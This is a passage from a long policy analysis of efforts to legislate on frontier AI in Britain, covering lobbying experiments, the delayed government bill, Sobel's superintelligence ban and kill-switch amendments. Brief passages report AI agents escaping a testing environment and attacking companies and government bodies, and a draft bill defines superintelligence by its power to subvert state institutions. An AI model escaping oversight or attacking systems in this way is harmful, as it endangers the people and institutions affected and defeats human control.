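Researchers have sometimes tested these methods on sitting legislators, nearly all of them in American states. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment most relevant to AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff and an AI think tank sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered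 neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only basic details about the think tank. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information raised it equally. In both parties, engagement was the same whether an email dealt with economic competition or social harm. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to respond. The result probably applies to Westminster too, where many members also know little about AI and a click doesn't commit them to a position. But the 30% increase is relative to the control group's engagement, which may have been very low, and a legislator who attends a webinar hasn't agreed to anything.

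Adam Zelizer's experiment is a closer match to ControlAI's briefings. He said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he had briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state in person. He prepared material on 16 real bills and briefed each legislator on four picked at random, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who hadn't. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer concluded that briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion all help legislators take positions. This fits with García Martínez's experience that supporters bring in other supporters. However, Zelizer was working for a caucus of the legislators themselves, and legislators may trust an outside campaign group less.

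Pressure from constituents has had larger measured effects. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University tested emails from constituents in favour of smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire, and estimated in MSUToday's *Ask the expert best practices to get legislator responses* that they raised legislators' support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. He and Rick Cole then randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about a bill. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reported that legislators who got at least one call were 11% to 12% more likely to support it, whatever their party and however safe their seat. The abstract that Washington Monthly quoted gives the effect as about 12 percentage points, which is a slightly different measure.

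Before a 2008 vote on spending in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters and sent half of the state's house members, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These members were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Magee's review also lists constituent surveys among the tactics that work on officials. ControlAI's poll is national, so an MP learns much less from it about the people who could vote her out.

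The results of these voting experiments apply poorly to Britain, where parties expect their MPs to vote together. An extra 12 points of private sympathy would rarely show in the vote unless the party allowed a free vote. Peers, who are half of the Westminster supporters on ControlAI's published list, have no constituents to call them. Members of Congress have constituents and more freedom from their party, but their large staffs handle much of the contact with constituents.

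Emails also sway legislators less than they once did. Cluverius, in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argues that legislators could take a full inbox as a sign that people cared enough to write, until writing became nearly free. They then had to judge messages by how far they trusted the sender. ControlAI's experience is consistent with this, since lgonza attributes very few signatures to its subscribers' emails. There is little evidence from Britain. In 2019, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues ran an experiment with 119,362 supporters of an anti-Brexit group, reported in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, but they measured whether mass emails got people to write to their MPs, not how the MPs responded.

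### Where the agreement breaks

British legislators who want an AI law disagree about which danger it should address first. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes them as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing harm that AI already does. Her examples of existing harm include damage to mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to fighting. Members who put present harms first can point to victims and to remedies that courts and regulators already understand. The counterargument is that extinction cannot be undone, so waiting for equally good evidence would mean acting too late.

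The two camps also need different laws. Rules on present harms mostly bind the employers, insurers and public bodies that use AI, while rules on catastrophic risk bind the few companies that build frontier models. One bill could do both, but it would give many more industries and departments a reason to object. Cross-party support might also be harder to keep. The parties split over racial discrimination in the American cases and over policing in the survey, and both are prominent among the present harms. Catastrophic risk has no history of dividing the parties in this way. Some present harms do unite them, though, most clearly privacy.

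Another division is between banning superintelligence and testing the models that companies already make. At Labour's 2026 conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. He said that developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners but are unlikely to have committed a crime. Narayan's claim was weak, but because the demand was for a ban, he could say that ministers had met it without a bill. He would have found it harder to say the same of a demand for compulsory tests, since British regulators plainly have no power to carry them out.

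Wiblin sees signs that supermajorities in Congress might support protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents. He sees no such signs yet for rules strong enough to slow the race between companies, which he thinks is the minimum that safety requires.

Growth is the third source of trouble. Republicans in the state survey were somewhat more likely than Democrats to say that regulation would stifle innovation, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.09). They were also about 31 points less willing to expand the government's own AI capacity and expertise, which was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). The second difference may matter more for frontier AI, because two parties can agree that models need independent tests and still disagree about whether to pay for a public body of specialists to run them. ControlAI's statement avoids the argument about growth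 by praising specialised AI, but a bill would have to define which systems count as specialised.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to become part of the existing division between the American parties, as trade and immigration did. Jacobson and colleagues see signs of this already, as developers' lobbying gets better organised and legislators move from mild measures to stronger ones. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Chinnu Parinandi reported that party alignment helped determine which states adopted consumer protection on AI and which used AI for economic development. But Heonuk Ha, on the same podcast, had found that Democrats in Congress were both more active on AI and more positive about promoting it, which doesn't fit a simple split between one party for regulation and another for industry.

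State legislators take their priorities from national politicians as well as from local voters, according to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, which has given Republicans a clear cue to do the same, but many have not followed it. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push for action, and Republican voters' views on AI are still close to those of Democratic voters. For now, the American parties differ more over how to regulate AI, and who should do it, than over whether to regulate it.

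Politicians who take a position not expected of their party may be especially useful to such a coalition. Magee describes an experiment by Adam Berinsky, with about 1,600 people, on the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels". Support for the reform was 51% without the rumour and 42% with it. When a prominent Republican corrected the rumour, support was 48%, but when a Democrat made the same correction, it was 37%. On that evidence, another Republican senator would probably do more for AI regulation than another Democrat.

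The British coalition is less balanced across parties than the American one, with few Conservative MPs and none from Reform UK. Opposition parties have also been able to criticise Labour for the lack of a bill without saying how they would respond to one. If ministers introduce one, the Conservative and Reform leaderships will have to decide how their MPs should vote.

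## Why has the British government not brought in the AI bill it promised?

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The party's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation" on the companies with the most powerful models. Labour won the election in July, and Kyle became technology secretary, heading the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By October 2026 the country had a new prime minister, DSIT no longer existed, and the government still hadn't introduced a bill.

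### The promise and its postponements

The King's Speech of July 2024 included a sentence on AI, but the printed text named no bill after it in square brackets, as it usually does after a promise. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) lists 40 bills and draft bills, none of them on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke, which had expected an AI bill, suspected that its text wasn't ready or that ministers wanted to consult further, although DSIT had been working on draft legislation. Nine days after the speech, Kyle said "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation", according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025).

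Ministers planned a narrow bill. It would have required companies to submit large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, to AISI for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The bill was due before Christmas 2024. On 3 December, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Kyle what the committee should hold him to account for over the next six months. Kyle named research, digital government and the empowerment of citizens, but not the AI bill (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024).

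Early in 2025, three Labour sources said the bill would wait until at least the summer. City AM reported that ministers did not want to discourage investment by American technology firms, while Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) said the bill might not appear at all.

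By the middle of the year Kyle was planning a different bill. It would cover both safety and copyright, and ministers wanted at least another year to work on it, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. It would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which sources expected to open around May 2026. In September 2025, before Kyle had introduced the bill, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, replaced him with Liz Kendall and made Kanishka Narayan the AI minister. A month later, Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* still described the bill as "forthcoming".

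The government's answers then became vaguer. In November a minister told peers "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 3 December Kendall told MPs that she expected no overarching AI bill in the next session, only laws on particular problems such as children's safety online (Hersey, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, 2025). In January 2026 Narayan replied to a written question about the timetable that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament).

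The new session opened on 13 May 2026 with 37 planned bills, by Osborne Clarke's count. The text of *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) doesn't mention AI. One of the bills would loosen the rules. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) explains that the Regulating for Growth Bill would let companies run controlled trials of AI tools without all the usual safeguards.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him at the time, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. His government abolished DSIT, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over science. Narayan got a seat at the cabinet table. At Labour's conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Then on 12 October, after weeks of alarming news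 about AI, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

Narayan's two statements are compatible, since a minister who promises to legislate where necessary still decides when it is necessary. The October speech did leave more room for legislation. ITPro reported that ministers were considering stronger protections against AI threats alongside the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the Lords, and were looking at how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. That bill could include a duty to report incidents, but compulsory testing of frontier models would fit less naturally in it.

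### Is superintelligence already illegal in Britain?

Narayan said at the conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. If so, a ban like the one Alex Sobel has proposed would add little.

The shortage of energy and data centres that Narayan cited may be real, but a shortage isn't a prohibition, and the government is trying to end it. Its progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes five "AI Growth Zones" that are adding data centres. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* quotes Narayan as saying in December 2026 that the long-term way to reduce the risks was to "build this stuff here".

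His copyright argument is no stronger. A developer can lawfully train on its own material or on material it has licensed, as the lawyer John Buyers told Breese. Copyright law therefore restricts where the training data comes from but not what the finished system can do, so even a superintelligent system would comply if it were trained on licensed text.

Copyright is also a poor way to control models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts over an image generator, claiming, among other things, that the company had copied its pictures for training. By the time of the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain, so it dropped that claim. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing described the case to Breese as the closest British courts had come to testing copyright law on AI development.

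Most of the danger to people in Britain would presumably come from systems built elsewhere. By early October 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from American companies had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Even a ban on building superintelligence in Britain would not have protected the country from such agents. Narayan came close to saying this when he warned that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". Sobel's bill has the same limitation, which is why it also calls for Britain to lead an international coalition against superintelligence.

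### What held the bill up

A Labour supporter of the bill, writing for LabourList in December 2025, blamed "competing priorities". Parliamentary time was short. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was on the government's list of planned bills in July 2024 and again in May 2026, and was still going through Parliament that October. A draft bill to ban conversion practices, which try to change a person's sexuality or gender identity, was also on both lists. Ministers had not named an AI bill, so it was likely to take even longer.

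A crowded timetable can explain a delay of some months, but ministers decide which bills go first, and a delay of two years looks more like a sign that other things mattered more to them. Each King's Speech includes the line "Other measures will be laid before you", so ministers can introduce a bill they have not announced. They had about 21 months to do so, as the first session of this parliament ran from July 2024 until 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The government did act on other parts of AI policy. Within a year it had completed 38 of the 50 actions in its plan to expand the use and development of AI. Narayan also took credit for a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

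The bill's growth in 2025 did more damage. A bill on testing would have concerned a few AI companies and one institute. Adding copyright brought in musicians, publishers and everyone else whose work the companies wanted to use, just after the two Houses had fought over it in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Kyle may have had good reasons, since a single large bill needs only one place in the timetable and can give several groups something they want. But the larger bill took longer to prepare, and his successor, Kendall, preferred separate laws on separate problems. Compulsory testing of frontier models was not among those she chose. Hersey (2026) described the government's approach as a "slow drip feed of changes".

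Newspapers and law firms most often attribute the early 2025 delay to fear of offending Washington. Their accounts seem to go back to one Guardian report that cited anonymous Labour sources, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. The explanation is still plausible. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" at an AI summit in Paris. Trump had already called European fines on American technology companies "a form of taxation", according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

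Ministers also had investment to protect. Kyle told the science committee that companies had committed £63 billion at the government's investment summit in 2024, of which £24.3 billion was directly for AI. It is hard to say whether a testing bill would have put any of that at risk, because the government never introduced one and neither Washington nor the companies had to show how they would respond.

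Changes of minister made it easier for the bill to disappear. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Onwurah asked Kendall about a policy roadmap that DSIT had promised for the summer, and said one reason for the delay was to make it fit the new minister's priorities. Kendall wanted "a good slot" to publish it and was aiming for January. If a reshuffle could delay a policy paper by half a year, it could easily do the same to a contested bill. Kendall still headed DSIT when she appeared before the committee on 8 July 2026, shortly before the department ceased to exist.

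Turnover is only part of the explanation, though. Kendall said her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's, and Narayan has been responsible for AI since September 2025 under both prime ministers, so someone who knew the promise well was in office throughout.

The government did not get as far as holding a consultation on the bill. Departments normally consult the public and industry before a bill of this kind, then publish a response and finish the drafting, which can take most of a year. Ministers repeated their commitment to legislate at London Tech Week in June 2025, but by September they had apparently not published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, and there was still none the following spring. As long as the consultation hadn't begun, ministers could keep promising a bill without choosing what should be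 in it.

AISI also reduced some of the pressure for a bill. Ministers can point to its more than one hundred technical experts and its budget, which is roughly eight times that of its American equivalent. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the American budget at about $10 million a year. As long as companies cooperate, the institute gives the government some of what a testing law would provide, without a fight in Parliament or with Washington. In 2026, however, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to AISI for testing before release, according to Mondaq. The bill ministers were planning two years earlier was meant to make such testing compulsory.

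### The case for waiting

One reasonable argument for not legislating yet is that AI changes too quickly for Parliament to keep up. The bill planned for 2024 was originally meant to have AISI test large language models. The most alarming incidents of summer 2026 involved agents that broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies. Ministers could claim that they avoided writing the wrong law, because a required test just before release might have done nothing to stop attacks that happened earlier.

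Critics can reply that a law doesn't need to specify the details of each test. Parliament could require companies to give AISI access to their models and let the institute change its methods as the technology develops. An act passed in 2025 would probably have needed amending by now, but amending an act is usually easier than passing a new one. The argument from speed could also justify delay indefinitely, since AI will presumably still be changing quickly in 2028.

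Ministers also say that the law already covers AI. In January 2026 Narayan listed data protection, competition, equality and copyright law, along with sector-specific rules, in another written answer published by Parallel Parliament. The month before, DSIT had insisted that this framework could keep pace with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. These laws do limit how British companies use AI. An employer that uses biased hiring software can already face a discrimination claim, for example. But they are a poor substitute for what the manifesto promised, which concerned the companies that build the most powerful models, because none of them provides for testing a model before release.

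Another difficulty is that few of these companies are British. A British law would affect the American ones mainly through their sales in Britain, and they might respond by releasing models there later, or not at all. Britain's light regulation may also attract business. City AM cited a Barclays survey in which 62% of executives considered Britain a more attractive base than Europe, although the survey doesn't show that AI rules were the reason.

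The small number of companies was part of Labour's original case for a law, however. A regulator supervising a "handful" of firms would be fairly cheap, and most businesses would never have to deal with it. Delay also hurts industry, because the government keeps promising a bill without publishing it, and companies have to guess what it will require. City AM thought that uncertainty about regulation was among the biggest drags on growth, and industry groups complained after the 2026 King's Speech that businesses still lacked clarity.

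*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) put most weight on international rules, arguing that no country could deal with AI alone. Burnham had already promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a "global code". Many of the critics also want international rules. Viscount Camrose, the former Conservative AI minister, has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. The disagreement is mostly about whether international rules or a British law should come first. The LabourList article called for Britain to lead negotiations on a worldwide ban and pass its own law as well. Britain would probably find it easier to ask other governments to regulate their companies if it had already regulated its own.

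An international agreement could take a very long time. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and most of the companies concerned are American. Even if the G20 agreed on a code in 2027, a British bill to carry it out could hardly begin before 2028, about three and a half years after the manifesto.

Narayan also drew an argument from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in factories, he said, but they achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, starting with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws, and he presented AISI as one such institution. The history supports him on the need for expertise, but Parliament created the inspectorate by law, in the Factory Act of 1833, which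 also gave inspectors the right to enter mills. AISI has far more staff but still needs a company's permission to test a model before release.

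## What have British parliamentarians achieved with their own bills, amendments and debates?

Members of both Houses have tried to legislate on AI without waiting for ministers. By late November 2026, none of their attempts had placed a legal duty on the companies that build frontier models. Their one clear success in changing a statute concerned copyright, and it created duties only for ministers.

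### Lord Holmes's two attempts

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, while his party was in government. It would have set up an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop or use AI would have had to appoint an officer responsible for its safe and fair use. Anyone training a model would have had to give the Authority a record of the copyrighted and other third-party material they used. The bill would have applied in all sectors, to a bank's credit-scoring software as well as to a frontier model.

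Peers passed Holmes's bill in May 2024, but the session ended later that month for a general election, before MPs could debate it. Viscount Camrose, the minister who had declined to support the bill in the Lords, signed ControlAI's statement after he left office. Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, under Labour, and it fell when that session ended.

Since then Holmes has mostly used questions and debates. In November 2025 he asked when ministers would consult on AI legislation and introduce a bill, but the minister couldn't confirm any timing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025). On 4 June 2026, three weeks after a King's Speech that left AI out, he led a short Lords debate and called for "a cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat who sits with Holmes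 on the Lords communications committee, wanted to go further than such a bill. He said that in the committee's briefings, technology companies promised a leap in productivity, while the warnings came mainly from the creative industries and from figures such as the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Pope (Westminster Brief).

When peers asked about AI legislation again on 16 July, the minister mentioned the Regulating for Growth Bill, according to Westminster Brief. The bill would relax some existing rules, although the peers wanted stricter ones.

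### A ban defined by its outcome

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is much narrower and much harsher than Holmes's. ControlAI published the text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced the bill the next day with a short speech under the ten minute rule. He told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

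ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by the harm an AI system could do, rather than by computing power or test scores. The definition covers any system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It won't become outdated when developers find ways to train stronger models with fewer chips, and it avoids an argument about what intelligence is.

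But nobody can safely build a system to find out whether it meets such a definition. The definition may also cover more than intended, because "circumvent" is a fairly low bar. If the damage to security is serious enough, a prosecutor could argue that the definition covers an agent that can break into government networks and evade the police, though few people would call that agent superintelligent.

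The draft deals with the first problem by also controlling what it calls precursors, things a developer would need or would probably produce on the way to superintelligence.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it and for what, and all suppliers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction | Developers take set precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid a material improvement |
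| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems carry out with material autonomy | Nobody may intentionally do it, with the same maximum penalties as for building superintelligence |

These rules would affect companies well before they came near superintelligence. Work designed to make a model materially better at one of the four skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, the main offence, which would carry up to life in prison. Good intentions would be no defence, so a company that trained a model to break into networks to help their owners fix weaknesses might be committing this offence. If a model improved by accident, courts would presume that the company had run a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that it ignored the risk or carried on when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

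The rule on automated research is easier to avoid. An AI system does not act with "material autonomy" if a person has approved its aims and methods before each important stage. A company could probably stay within the law by having a researcher approve each stage, even if the approvals became a formality.

Under the bill, companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of the model. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to a system and test it without letting the company watch or keep the detailed results, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass. Ministers could halt an activity for six months at a time even if nobody had broken the law. The bill includes the compulsory access to models that Labour once planned to give AISI, but its other measures are far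 more drastic. A government that disliked the ban could copy the inspection powers into its own bill.

The offences would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain or someone in Britain directs it. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would presumably be the most exposed of the leading companies. For everyone else, the draft relies on diplomacy. It would oblige the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and convene ministers from several countries every six months.

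On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said that the bill was not the "right approach", but that it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers followed three days later. The signatories included 15 former ministers, one of them the Conservative Zac Goldsmith (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". Several of the people named in press reports, including John McDonnell, Lord Butler and Baroness Foster, were already on ControlAI's list. The letter increased the pressure on the government but brought the bill no new votes in the Commons, and the government didn't change its answer.

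### Twelfth in the queue

Sobel's private member's bill was unlikely to become law because he hadn't won a place in the Commons lottery. Only about one in 85 private members' bills introduced outside the lottery became law in the sessions from 2010 to 2024. According to Parallel Parliament, such a bill is unlikely to progress unless it is near the top of the day's list or nobody opposes it.

MPs debate private members' bills on Fridays from 9.30am to 2.30pm, in the order listed, and a single debate can take up most of the day. At 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs haven't reached, and any MP can stop a bill by shouting "Object", without giving a reason. Government whips often do this.

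The bill's sponsor then names another Friday, when the same thing can happen again. Westminster Brief reproduces the official record of one such afternoon in 2025, when members objected to one bill after another, including bills on climate and nature and on proportional representation. The climate bill's sponsors had to postpone it until 29 May 2026, but the session ended a month earlier, so the bill fell.

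Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November 2026. In late October, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 bills. A Liberal Democrat bill on homes and planning was first, and five of the others ahead of Sobel's belonged to Sir Christopher Chope, the Conservative MP for Christchurch who blocked the upskirting bill in 2018. One of his five, on the Bank of England's inflation targets, had the same title as a bill that members blocked on that Friday in 2025.

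The bill on superintelligence had almost no chance of being debated, because eleven bills were ahead of it and only five hours were available. It could realistically advance only if nobody in the chamber objected at 2.30, including the whips of a government that had already rejected it. Even if it had advanced, ministers would still have had to propose a money resolution to pay for the inspectors.

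Sobel and ControlAI must have known these odds. They could still expect the bill to produce publicity, a worked-out text and a public answer from the government, and they had all three within a day of its introduction.

### What members got onto the record

Peers discussed superintelligence three times in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January, in a committee room where peers don't vote. He feared that the country had "a window of only, say, five years" to protect itself, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Leong, who replied for the government, referred to a recent warning from the head of MI5 and agreed that advanced AI had become relevant to national security (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). Campaigners can usefully quote this admission, but it didn't commit ministers to a law.

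On 26 January, Lord Hunt raised superintelligence at question time. The reply in Westminster Brief said that there was debate over how to define superintelligence and whether it could be achieved, and pointed to AISI's work on emerging risks. This was more guarded than ministers' statement to the Commons the month before that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Both statements can be true, but the later reply gives ministers less reason to act quickly.

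Three days later Hunt, who thanked ControlAI for its support, led a debate on his proposed moratorium. Parallel Parliament reports that supporters of international action pointed to agreements that over 98% of the world's nations had ratified. They also took up Baroness Harding's comparison, made on 26 January, with the committee on fertility treatment that Baroness Warnock chaired in the 1980s. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on human embryo research before scientists could keep an embryo alive for that long, and Parliament later made the limit law.

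The comparison is a good answer to the claim that Parliament can't regulate a technology before it exists, but it is less helpful in deciding what the rule should say. The embryo rule sets a limit of 14 days, which a laboratory can count and an inspector can check. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how close an AI system is to superintelligence, so ControlAI's draft needs pages of definitions to set its limit.

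The Commons has given the subject less time. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, led a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall on 10 December 2025. Part of it dealt with chatbots that advised people with eating disorders on losing more weight (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Debates on AI in general tend to turn to specific harms like this, because members raise the cases that they and their constituents know about.

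Ben Lake, one of the four Plaid Cymru MPs who signed ControlAI's statement, secured a backbench debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November 2026. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, which is accurate only if "chamber" excludes Westminster Hall. Lake planned to ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership through the G20. His first demand closely follows the statement he had signed, which suggests that ControlAI's wording had reached Commons business. This was real progress for a campaign that had begun with cold emails two years earlier.

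Select committees have gone into more detail. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, its report referred to the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. The committee had questioned Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in February. Its transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records that the members present included Sir Desmond Swayne, one of the few Conservative MPs on ControlAI's list, and that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, attended as a guest.

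The kind of bill the human rights committee wanted would cover far more than frontier AI, including decisions that public bodies and employers already make with software. It would be closer to Holmes's bill than to Sobel's. By the end of November the business and science committee had also asked for legislation, though it concentrated on testing and the power to stop a release. Two cross-party committees were therefore telling ministers to legislate, but they did not agree on how much the law should cover. That disagreement may make it easier for the government to accept the idea of legislation and put off the details.

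### A switch for the data centres

In March 2026, six months before his own bill, Sobel proposed a smaller measure, new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to large data centres. His amendment, supported by more than ten MPs from several parties, would have given ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres in an emergency involving AI. ControlAI, which worked on the clause with Sobel, called it a "kill switch".

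The clause defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". A system would apparently have to meet all three conditions, and the third is nearly impossible to judge in advance. The September bill improved on this definition by dropping the third condition and concentrating on British institutions.

Peers proposed similar powers after the bill reached the Lords, so MPs evidently hadn't added the clause. The peers' amendments would let the secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government publicly rejected the idea. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain couldn't "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access in Britain wouldn't stop people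 from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

This objection is fair against the name "kill switch" but weaker against the power itself. A British minister can't switch off a model that runs in Virginia. But if a dangerous system were running in a British data centre, the government would presumably want to be able to stop it there, whatever happened abroad. The more practical difficulty is that hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centre, so a minister would hesitate to use the power except in a disaster. The bill already lets ministers give directions to the organisations it regulates when a threat to their systems endangers national security. Ministers could argue that the amendment would add little to this, though they made a different argument.

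Peers can still vote for the amendments even though ministers have rejected them. The Lords' last fight with the government over AI is the best guide to what they might gain.

### Five defeats over copyright

In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. Authors, newspapers and musicians, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, objected. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mostly concerned the sharing and protection of data, was already going through the Lords. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits as an independent peer, proposed amendments to it that would have made AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used, so that owners could enforce their existing rights.

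| Lords votes in 2025 | For Kidron's amendment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 287 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

The Commons removed Kidron's clauses after the January vote, and peers added a new version in May. MPs then rejected it on the ground that it would require public money, over which the Commons has the final say. By convention the Lords don't insist on the same text after that, so Kidron reworded the amendment after each rejection. This also kept the bill alive, because a bill is lost if each House repeats its position and neither offers an alternative.

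Peers had more power than usual over this bill because it started in the Lords. The Parliament Acts, which allow the Commons to override the Lords after a delay, don't apply to such bills. If the peers had held out, ministers would have had to give way or lose a bill they wanted. But peers are reluctant to defy the elected House indefinitely, and on 11 June they let the bill pass without Kidron's amendment. It became law eight days later.

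In return, parliamentarians secured three government documents on AI and copyright. Sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 require the government to publish an assessment of the economic effects of its copyright options and a report on how AI developers use copyrighted work, both within nine months, and to give Parliament a progress statement after six months. Ministers had first offered to publish the assessment and report within twelve months, but shortened the deadline during the dispute. None of these sections requires an AI company to disclose anything.

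Five defeats, four of them by more than a hundred votes, had therefore produced deadlines for ministers. The deadlines still had some value, because a government that must publish its reasoning by a fixed date can't put off a subject as easily as this one put off its AI bill. A similar clause on frontier AI would have forced ministers to publish a plan by a known date, which is more than the campaign for binding regulation had obtained by November 2026.

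Peers who want a kill switch start from a weaker position than Kidron did. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began in the Commons, so the Parliament Acts could eventually allow it to pass without the Lords' consent. These peers also have no ally like the creative industries, where thousands of well-known people had income at stake. But ministers need the bill soon and have been trying to pass it since 2024, so a few government defeats might be enough to win a report or a narrower power.

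### Influence under the government's name

A list of defeated amendments can make Parliament look weaker than it is. In *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), Meg Russell and Daniel Gover studied twelve government bills from 2005 to 2012, analysing 4,361 amendments and conducting more than 120 interviews. Because the same idea may appear in several amendments at different stages of a bill, they traced each idea through the bill's whole passage instead of only counting votes.

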